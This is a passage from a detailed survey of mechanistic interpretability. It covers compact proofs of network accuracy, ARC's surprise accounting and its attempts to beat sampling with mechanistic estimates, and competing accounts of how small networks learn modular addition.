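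Depth makes the problem worse, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If every layer can double the incoming error and adds 0.1 of its own, the worst-case error after ten layers is about 102. The maximum-finding transformers have only one layer, and their proofs already give much weaker guarantees when they bound four matrices separately.

### From group operations to language models

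*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reconciled two conflicting accounts of how networks learn group operations and used compact proofs to check its own account. It obtained bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a bound turned out not to fit the explanation, so in those cases the failed proofs were signs of a real error in it. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the more detailed explanation also gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

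In these studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to build one from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's errors from layer to layer. One source of error is that several features can affect the same neuron, so their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of that neuron's total feature input. Penalising these interactions during the crosscoder's training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but they are still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

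Other recent guarantees cover less than a model's overall accuracy. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it imitates when someone rewords a given sentence. They build a region of possible activations around the sentence separately for each layer, because their software can't yet follow the rewordings through a whole language model. In GPT-2, both the guaranteed limit and the largest errors they found by searching for bad cases grew in later layers, so loose proofs weren't the only cause of the higher limit.

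Retraining one autoencoder with the test in mind cut the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest after a rewording. This may be largely due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar guarantees for attention, extending a finding about one input to a limited range of inputs around it.

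### Whether proof is too strict

ARC funded the work on maximum-finding transformers but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to cover every way in which parts of a network might interact, even those incidental to what the network does. In its example, a neuron that detects curves in an image model feeds into a later neuron. To prove what the later neuron does, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels the first. In practice, they assume this unless someone finds a neuron that does.

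Proving that something has no hidden structure is generally hard. If we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0, but this is much harder to prove than to guess. Likewise, recognising the hash function MD5 in Jane Street's puzzle network doesn't give us a short proof of how often the network outputs 1. ARC therefore prefers heuristic explanations, which estimate performance by assuming that no further structure exists until someone points it out. Its estimate for a maximum-finding transformer came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

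In response to worries about larger models, Gross and colleagues argue that networks are hard to prove things about because they are hard to understand. But they also suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If this suspicion is right, a loose bound may mean either that the researchers missed something or that there was nothing more to find, so by itself it is weak evidence that an explanation is incomplete.

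A short proof with a tight bound is much stronger evidence. It covers every input, so it doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled, and nobody can improve the result by choosing a favourable ablation method. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the same research programme, adds that formal proofs could make automated interpretability trustworthy. People could check a proof without trusting the AI system that wrote the explanation. For small networks with a precisely defined task, it seems reasonable to ask for such a proof before accepting that an explanation accounts for the network's accuracy.

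Even a tight bound on accuracy wouldn't meet the other demands on an explanation. The cubic proof bounds how much position effects can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't describe those effects or identify which inputs the network gets wrong.

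## Measuring how much of the performance remains unexplained

ARC grades a heuristic explanation by how surprising a network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation. The length of a proof and the tightness of a bound don't apply here, because a heuristic explanation doesn't prove anything.

ARC treats explaining a trained network as producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, which is an estimate derived from the network's structure without averaging over sample runs. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network has to pick one of ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC counts this as a mechanistic estimate, but if the network is actually right 95% of the time, nearly all of its performance is still unexplained.

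### Surprise in bits

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A coin that lands the way you called it carries one bit, and a one-in-eight event carries three. The method ARC calls surprise accounting adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The unexplained part of a network's performance can be measured as two amounts. The first covers every fact that the explanation relies on without giving a reason for it, such as that a certain weight is positive. The second is how unlikely the network's performance still is once we accept those facts. These amounts correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added into a single score because both are measured in bits.

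ARC's example is a circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and feeds them into two halves. Each half is a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and some wires carry a NOT, which reverses their value. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
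| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output takes one bit to record, because it could as easily have been FALSE. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so once the gate is known, each TRUE takes only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits.

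The NOTs follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching wires. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven, either both wires do or neither does. This makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Specifying the pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so the pattern hardly seems worth noticing.

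One half of the circuit is a copy of the other with the inputs negated and the ANDs and ORs exchanged. Because "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the two halves always output opposite values. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE, and nothing about its output is left unexplained.

To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the circuit, also measured in bits. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes k bits, so keeping the best of 1,024 random networks takes ten. ARC made its circuit by choosing one half at random, copying it in mirrored form and joining the halves with an OR. A circuit with every gate and NOT chosen at random would have this form about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries, so the selection amounts to about 23 bits. The total surprise is also 23 bits, which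 leaves no reason to look for a better explanation. There was a reason when the total was 107 bits, because that was far more than the selection could account for.

ARC defines full understanding of a network as having a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. With this definition, researchers can tell when to stop, which is otherwise hard for a network that never had source code.

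Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that gives the shortest description of the data. But under that principle we would replace ARC's circuit with one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas in surprise accounting we have to explain the circuit we were given.

### When a lookup table is good enough

A lookup table of the ten-parameter network's answers for all ordered pairs of different whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 9,900 rows. Before looking inside the network, we would expect it to get each row right half the time, so each row adds one bit, for a total of 9,900 bits. The network's ten weights, at 32 bits each, hold only 320 bits, and training can't have put more optimisation into the weights than they can hold. The table is therefore far from full understanding, even though all its entries are correct.

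Suppose a network names the capitals of 200 countries, choosing each answer from the 200 capitals. A table of the right answers takes 200 × log₂(200), or about 1,530 bits. If no rule connects countries to capitals, training had to supply about that much information too, and no explanation could be better than the table. If the network had learned to add "City" to names like Mexico and Guatemala, an explanation that included that rule would be slightly shorter than the table.

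ARC therefore considers a table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. This seems right, but it is hard to check, because failing to think of a rule doesn't show that there is none. So we still need to know how many bits of optimisation went into the network.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

*AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of task. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with d neurons and n inputs has d weights that read the inputs, d² that carry activations forward and d × n that produce the scores.

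| Neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

For the trained ten-parameter network, ARC first rescales the neurons, which doesn't change the outputs and so adds no bits to the total. It then checks the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four that carry activations forward is larger or smaller than 1. That makes 14 yes-or-no facts, or 14 bits.

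We can see the rest by plotting every pair of inputs a and b as a point on a plane. The 14 facts imply that the plane divides into six slices that meet at the centre. They also imply that in each slice, the first score differs from the second by a positive multiple of b minus a positive multiple of a. In four of the slices, the network is right as long as the correct multiple is larger. Checking this takes 4 bits.

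The other two slices contain the near-ties, where a is close to b, so the two multiples have to be almost equal. ARC found that they are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in each slice. This adds 11 bits for each slice, bringing the total to 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits.

These facts also give the error rate. Inputs from a standard normal distribution fall equally often in every direction from the centre, and the network is wrong only in two thin slivers between the line a = b and the line where its answer changes. Together the slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π, or 1 in 12,900. The measured error rate is about 1 in 13,000, so almost nothing about it remains unexplained.

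ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in this network, since training probably did have to make those multiples nearly equal, and it is comfortable calling this full understanding. However, the account covers accuracy, while training minimised cross-entropy loss. ARC says the two are closely related and does not discuss the difference, but a full explanation of the loss would also need the sizes of the weights.

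ARC also wouldn't accept the same kind of explanation for a deeper network. Checking slices one at a time is close to brute force, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. The weights of the 432-parameter network hold about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used even one bit for each of 20,000 pieces would need more bits than training could have stored in the weights.

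With 32 parameters, brute force already takes too much computation to count. ARC got around this by using approximate symmetries in the network, so that one check could replace several. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, one requiring less computation than the other. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the ten-parameter one.

### What a hand-built network leaves out

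In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. Two of the 16 neurons form a nearly separate circuit. Call the latest number x. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before x, or zero if all of them were negative, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which x exceeds that. Their sum is the largest number so far, and other neurons use it:

| Neuron | Approximate activation | After reading 3, 8, 5 |
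|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before x | 8 |
| 4 | How far x exceeds that number | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus x | 3 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number just before x | 0 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two places before x | 3 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. In the example, leaving out the 8 lowers neuron 6's maximum from 8 to 5, but leaving out the 3 doesn't change neuron 1's maximum.

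ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. This network doesn't explain the trained one, since it has 22 neurons instead of 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of the hand-built network's. Eleven of the trained neurons remain unexplained, most of them densely connected to the others. ARC's descriptions of the other five are only approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

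The two networks must also give different answers on at least 3.7% of inputs, because their accuracies differ by that much. The hand-built network is good evidence that this kind of network can do the task by comparing maxima, but it doesn't show why the trained one is wrong on 4.7% of inputs.

One of two readers who tried to take the analysis in ARC's post further found that four neurons closely track a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, in proportions that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. This combination accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the four neurons' activations, though nearer 95% on some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

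The other reader, Martin Keane, found that almost any ablation badly hurts performance, so the network seems to need all its neurons. He also found that it encodes the answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. If we know which neurons are active at each step, the steps combine into one linear calculation. When the largest number comes first, three combinations of activations then account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores.

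Someone replying to Keane asked him to estimate the network's accuracy using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed ones. Keane's later analysis still took the pattern of active neurons as known, and it covered only the two largest numbers. He had found that the network is right 100% of the time when all the other inputs are zero, so the errors come from the eight smaller numbers, which his analysis leaves out.

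No published method seems to have met ARC's challenge for this network as of early December 2026. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, where an estimator has to use a network's structure.

### Error against computing cost

ARC's challenge requires an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, which ARC generally considers easier than full understanding.

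We can estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy by running it on N random inputs and counting the share it gets right. The average squared error of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true accuracy. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes 40,000 runs. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations.

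The ten-parameter network passes easily, because a handful of operations gave its accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to be that precise. ARC roughly matched sampling on the 32-parameter network and would regard doing so on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough.

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that this is always possible. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights. If the estimator is given the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, it should have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

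An explanation could score well just by including the network's accuracy. ARC therefore picks a question at random from a large family after the explanation is fixed, and measures the estimator's average error over that family, so one lucky guess isn't enough. For the *AlgZoo* networks, a version that takes little compute is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy, then test the method on many noisy copies. Training fresh networks from different random seeds is a better test but takes more compute.

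This appeals to ARC because it could help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the failure once. Someone who knew the conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

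### What counts as mechanistic

The rule against sampling also forbids assuming, without a structural reason, that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes a 20-bit input, a rough argument from its structure puts its average output at 0, and it then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we test. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the tests change the estimate for only those 100 inputs.

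If the network does always output 1, that answer is badly wrong. ARC thinks there would then be a short structural reason for the constant output, and that the estimator should get the answer right once the explanation includes that reason. The estimator may still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't assume that the others resemble them.

Winer applies the same rule to the parts of a network and to anything built out of them. For example, we can't assume that two neurons that were correlated on 100 samples are correlated in general. But Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that readers won't come away with a complete sense of it.

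ARC spent about a person-year on a conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute for a definition of "mechanistic". The conjecture concerns the sum of an estimator's squared errors with a budget of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, these errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, so the sum grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum finite, which means beating sampling by a logarithmic factor. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum.

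In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture just as ARC was about to publish. They checked it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The counterexample refutes one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false. The property was already an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its sample points evenly, often has it but isn't mechanistic.

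Hilton and colleagues treat the result as only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which requires a method only to match sampling. That is fair, but the test remains partly informal, because passing depends both on a method's error, which anyone can measure, and on whether the method is mechanistic, which is for now a matter of judgement.

### Beating sampling on random networks

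ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The paper estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

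If the input to a single ReLU neuron is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. In the hand-built ten-parameter network, Q′ is the ReLU of a − b, which has standard deviation √2, so the average of Q′ is about 0.56. We can calculate this from the weights and the input distribution alone.

In later layers the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the averages, followed by the variances and covariances. The higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve and are zero for an exact one. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K. Its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

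For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the researchers proved that the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. (These factors count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method often loses, because ARC has not optimised the code.)

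The mechanistic method did especially well on rare events. The researchers set a threshold that the output seldom crosses and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic method was still accurate to within 30% when the probability was about 1 in 570,000.

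*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods for other random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC can estimate the behaviour of a random network with four hidden layers and 327,680 parameters, but not that of a trained network with 432. Nobody selected the random weights for anything, so there are no bits of optimisation to account for and the estimator needs no explanation of the network. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and a method that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder (*Mechanistic estimation for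 wide random MLPs*).

### A contest that sampling was winning

In late May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods, beginning with a warm-up round. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

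The first prize round used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, far deeper than those on which ARC's method had done well. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. The compute budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

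That round closed on 17 October, and its final results don't seem to be public yet. We also can't learn much from the entries about why sampling did well. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so a few months of entries can't refute it. But the first round is evidence that beating sampling on deep networks is hard even when the weights are random, and the 432-parameter network is in effect ten layers deep, since it applies the same weights once for each number in its input.

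### What the bit count takes for granted

Noticing that the circuit's last gate is an OR adds one bit to the count because ARC assumed that the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, the same fact would add two bits. If people who build such circuits nearly always end them with an OR, it would add almost nothing. Every bit count depends on a reference class, which is a set of things the network might have been and a probability for each. ARC accepts that its choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and has not found a principled way to choose one.

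The 40 bits for the ten-parameter network depend on similar choices. One part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits only if every ratio between the two multiples was about equally likely beforehand. We could also argue for 39 bits, because swapping the two neurons gives an equivalent network with different signs, so two patterns of signs would have worked. One bit makes little difference here, but a larger network has far more of these choices.

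The other side of the comparison, how much selection went into the network, is even harder to measure. ARC knew the amount for its circuit because it had built the circuit. Training doesn't pick a network from a list of candidates, so the selection can't be counted directly. The number of bits needed to store the weights gives only an upper limit. For the ten-parameter network that limit is 320 bits, eight times as many as ARC's explanation requires, and for the 432-parameter network it is about 14,000 bits. If someone produced an explanation of the larger network with a total surprise of 5,000 bits, nobody could say at present whether it was complete or missed most of the structure.

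The definition still seems useful for ranking explanations. Two people who agree on a reference class can say which of two explanations of the same network leaves less unexplained, even if neither knows what the total should be.

A network could have a good explanation that nobody could find from its finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can learn anything from the code except the program's outputs. Winer concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and that researchers should watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

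### Explanations that people can't read

ARC doesn't require that a person understand the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects most networks to contain structures too complex for people to grasp in full. The explanation would be in a formal language and might be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC calls this full, algorithmic understanding, as opposed to the partial, human understanding that most of the field seeks.

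The estimator might not be able to check the explanation either. Suppose training tried many random networks and kept one that did well by luck. An algorithm that watched this happen can report that the network was lucky, but it can't give a short argument that someone with only the weights could verify. ARC thinks the estimator should trust such reports, because researchers can test the whole method's accuracy across many training runs.

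That is reasonable if the aim is to predict how often a network will fail. It is a poor fit for people who want to read the program a network has learned. ARC says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps isn't "interpretability". With ten parameters, the two aims coincide because a reader can check all 40 bits by hand.

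## A test case: networks trained on modular addition

To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them as usual and take the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes it that way. Between the two papers, other groups found a second algorithm, analyzed a layer that the first account had treated as a black box, and disputed whether the two algorithms are really different. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs and its mathematics is very well understood, so if anyone has fully interpreted a trained network with hundreds of neurons, it should be one of these.

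### Adding by rotation

The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each candidate answer c from 0 to 112. It has four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs. It quickly memorised those, but started getting the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

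The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. In addition modulo 5, for example, each number n is at n × 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°. That is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them with the identity

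cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. For 3 and 4, this gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The last step scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the next-best answers 0.998, because neighbouring positions modulo 113 are only about 3° apart. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it by a different fraction of a turn on each circle: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113. The numerators are the network's "key frequencies". An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost one turn, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five circles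 count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

### The original evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the weights. The matrix that turns input numbers into activations contains only six frequencies of any size, and the rest of the network makes significant use of five. The matrix that turns neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along the ten matching directions, the sine or cosine of a + b accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. A formula with a single frequency also closely fitted 433 of the 512 neurons.

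Ablations supported this. Removing any key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

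The explanation also helped show why grokking looks so sudden. Tracking the key frequencies during training showed that the network had built up the rotation algorithm gradually, well before it began to succeed on new pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped later, as it lost its memorised answers.

When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of its original value. The real scores therefore contain something that the formula omits and that makes the network slightly worse. Their account also described what enters and leaves the ReLU layer but didn't explain how neurons that only add and cut off at zero could produce the products in the identity.

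### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that not all of them seemed to use the rotation algorithm, which they named the Clock. In some networks, they fixed the attention so that it gave every position the same weight. These networks can only add their representations of a and b before the ReLU layer, and they use an algorithm the researchers called the Pizza.

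Pizza takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle. Modulo 5, three pairs add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 72° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 3 and 4 | 252° | 0.81 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 252° is directly opposite 72°. Doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2. Each sum has its own line, and the regions around these lines divide the disc like slices of pizza.

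This method is weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. If x and y are the angles of a and b, Pizza's score for each candidate is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|. So the right answer's score should depend on how far apart a and b are on the circle.

It did in the networks with fixed attention, but mostly didn't in an ordinary transformer. When the researchers kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Gradually strengthening the attention moved networks from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to mix the two.

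In the same study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers as circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may have narrowly failed it. Still, as of 2023, "the algorithm for modular addition" described only a minority of the networks that had learned the task.

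### What the ReLU layer does

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how Pizza networks double an angle with ReLU neurons. Each neuron mainly uses one frequency and has its own offset, φ. Let s be the direction of the midpoint and t the angle of candidate c. Leaving aside the distance from the centre, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(s + φ)), and it contributes that activation times cos(t + 2φ) to the candidate's score. If there are many neurons with evenly spread offsets, their total approximates an integral over a full turn:

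∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Since 2s is the angle of a + b, the result is largest for the right answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The formula requires a neuron's output offset to be twice its input offset, and this was almost exactly true in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely. The estimate differed from the true area by 3–5%.

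The researchers also wanted to prove an upper limit on this error without running every input. The limits they could prove were 48–70%, more than ten times the real error. They say the gap exists because they don't completely understand how the network does the integration. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one part of the curve and too sparse in the next, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for this. The input and output frequencies also matched for every neuron in only 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds.

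They also explained why the scores of their Pizza network, taken as a whole, fit the Clock formula better (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the Pizza formula (0.86). Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave boosts the right answer when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where Pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they played little part in the predictions. A network whose scores look like the Clock's may therefore be running Pizza with a correction.

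### Retesting the original account

Palumbo and colleagues applied their four axioms to Nanda and colleagues' network. In their view, the original evidence resembled the two component checks but, unlike the prefix checks, didn't test how errors build up. The explanation passed with no mismatches, which put the error rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence.

This depends on when two intermediate values count as equal. The explanation's second step produces sines and cosines of a + b, which are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues treated two sets of values as equal if they had identical effects on everything that followed, in both the network and the explanation. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the equivalence checks for this step failed on every input.

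They conclude that the explanation satisfies the axioms but that the model's behaviour "is not fully captured". The second half seems more important. If values count as equal whenever they lead to the same answer, comparing them is much like comparing the answers, and a network that is always right will pass easily. The rounding test is harsh, since it counts 0.449 and 0.451 as different. But the two results together show only that the network's intermediate values do the same job as the explanation's, not that they are the same.

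### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number between 0 and 14 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If these are 2 and 1, the number must be 11. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the network can do something similar. The neurons at one frequency narrow the answer down to an arc of that frequency's circle, and only the right answer is near the middle of the arc on every circle. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks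 they trained followed this pattern.

McCracken and colleagues assume that the input to each neuron in the first ReLU layer is a wave in a plus a wave in b. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, networks of up to four layers stayed fully accurate across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. Nanda and colleagues had described their neurons with products of waves, but they fitted the values after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the values before it. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a ReLU can turn sums of waves into products.

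An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks and examined a group of neurons that share a frequency. Before the ReLU, the group's values form a flat disc, as in a Pizza network, instead of the Clock's circle. They then trained 703 ordinary transformers and 703 with fixed attention, and found that the neurons of both kinds had very similar offsets.

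Results in Zhong and colleagues' appendices weaken this conclusion. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers contain the product terms that the Clock requires, and one of their measures still separates the two kinds of network fairly well, though not in every case. There is good evidence that the two kinds share most of their structure, but weaker evidence that attention never does any of the multiplying.

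### A "full mechanistic interpretation" modulo 23

The most complete account so far covers a simpler network, with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons and no attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that the weights of every neuron follow a cosine with a single frequency, and that the neurons together use all 11 frequencies available modulo 23. Each neuron's contribution is a signal for the right answer mixed with noise that depends on its offset. When the offsets are evenly spread, nearly all the noise cancels. For the inputs x and y, the score of candidate c is then proportional to

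−1 + (23/2)[c = x + y] + (23/4)[c = 2x] + (23/4)[c = 2y]

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo 23 and 0 otherwise. For 3 and 5, the right answer, 8, gets 10.5. The candidates 6 and 10 get 4.75, because they are double the inputs, and all the others get −1.

The formula is exact for an idealised network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and has the same number of neurons at each frequency. To justify replacing the ReLU with squaring, the researchers swapped the activation function in the trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to 3.6% with cubes. This identifies the part of the ReLU that produces correct answers, but doesn't show that the trained network's scores have the exact sizes that the formula gives.

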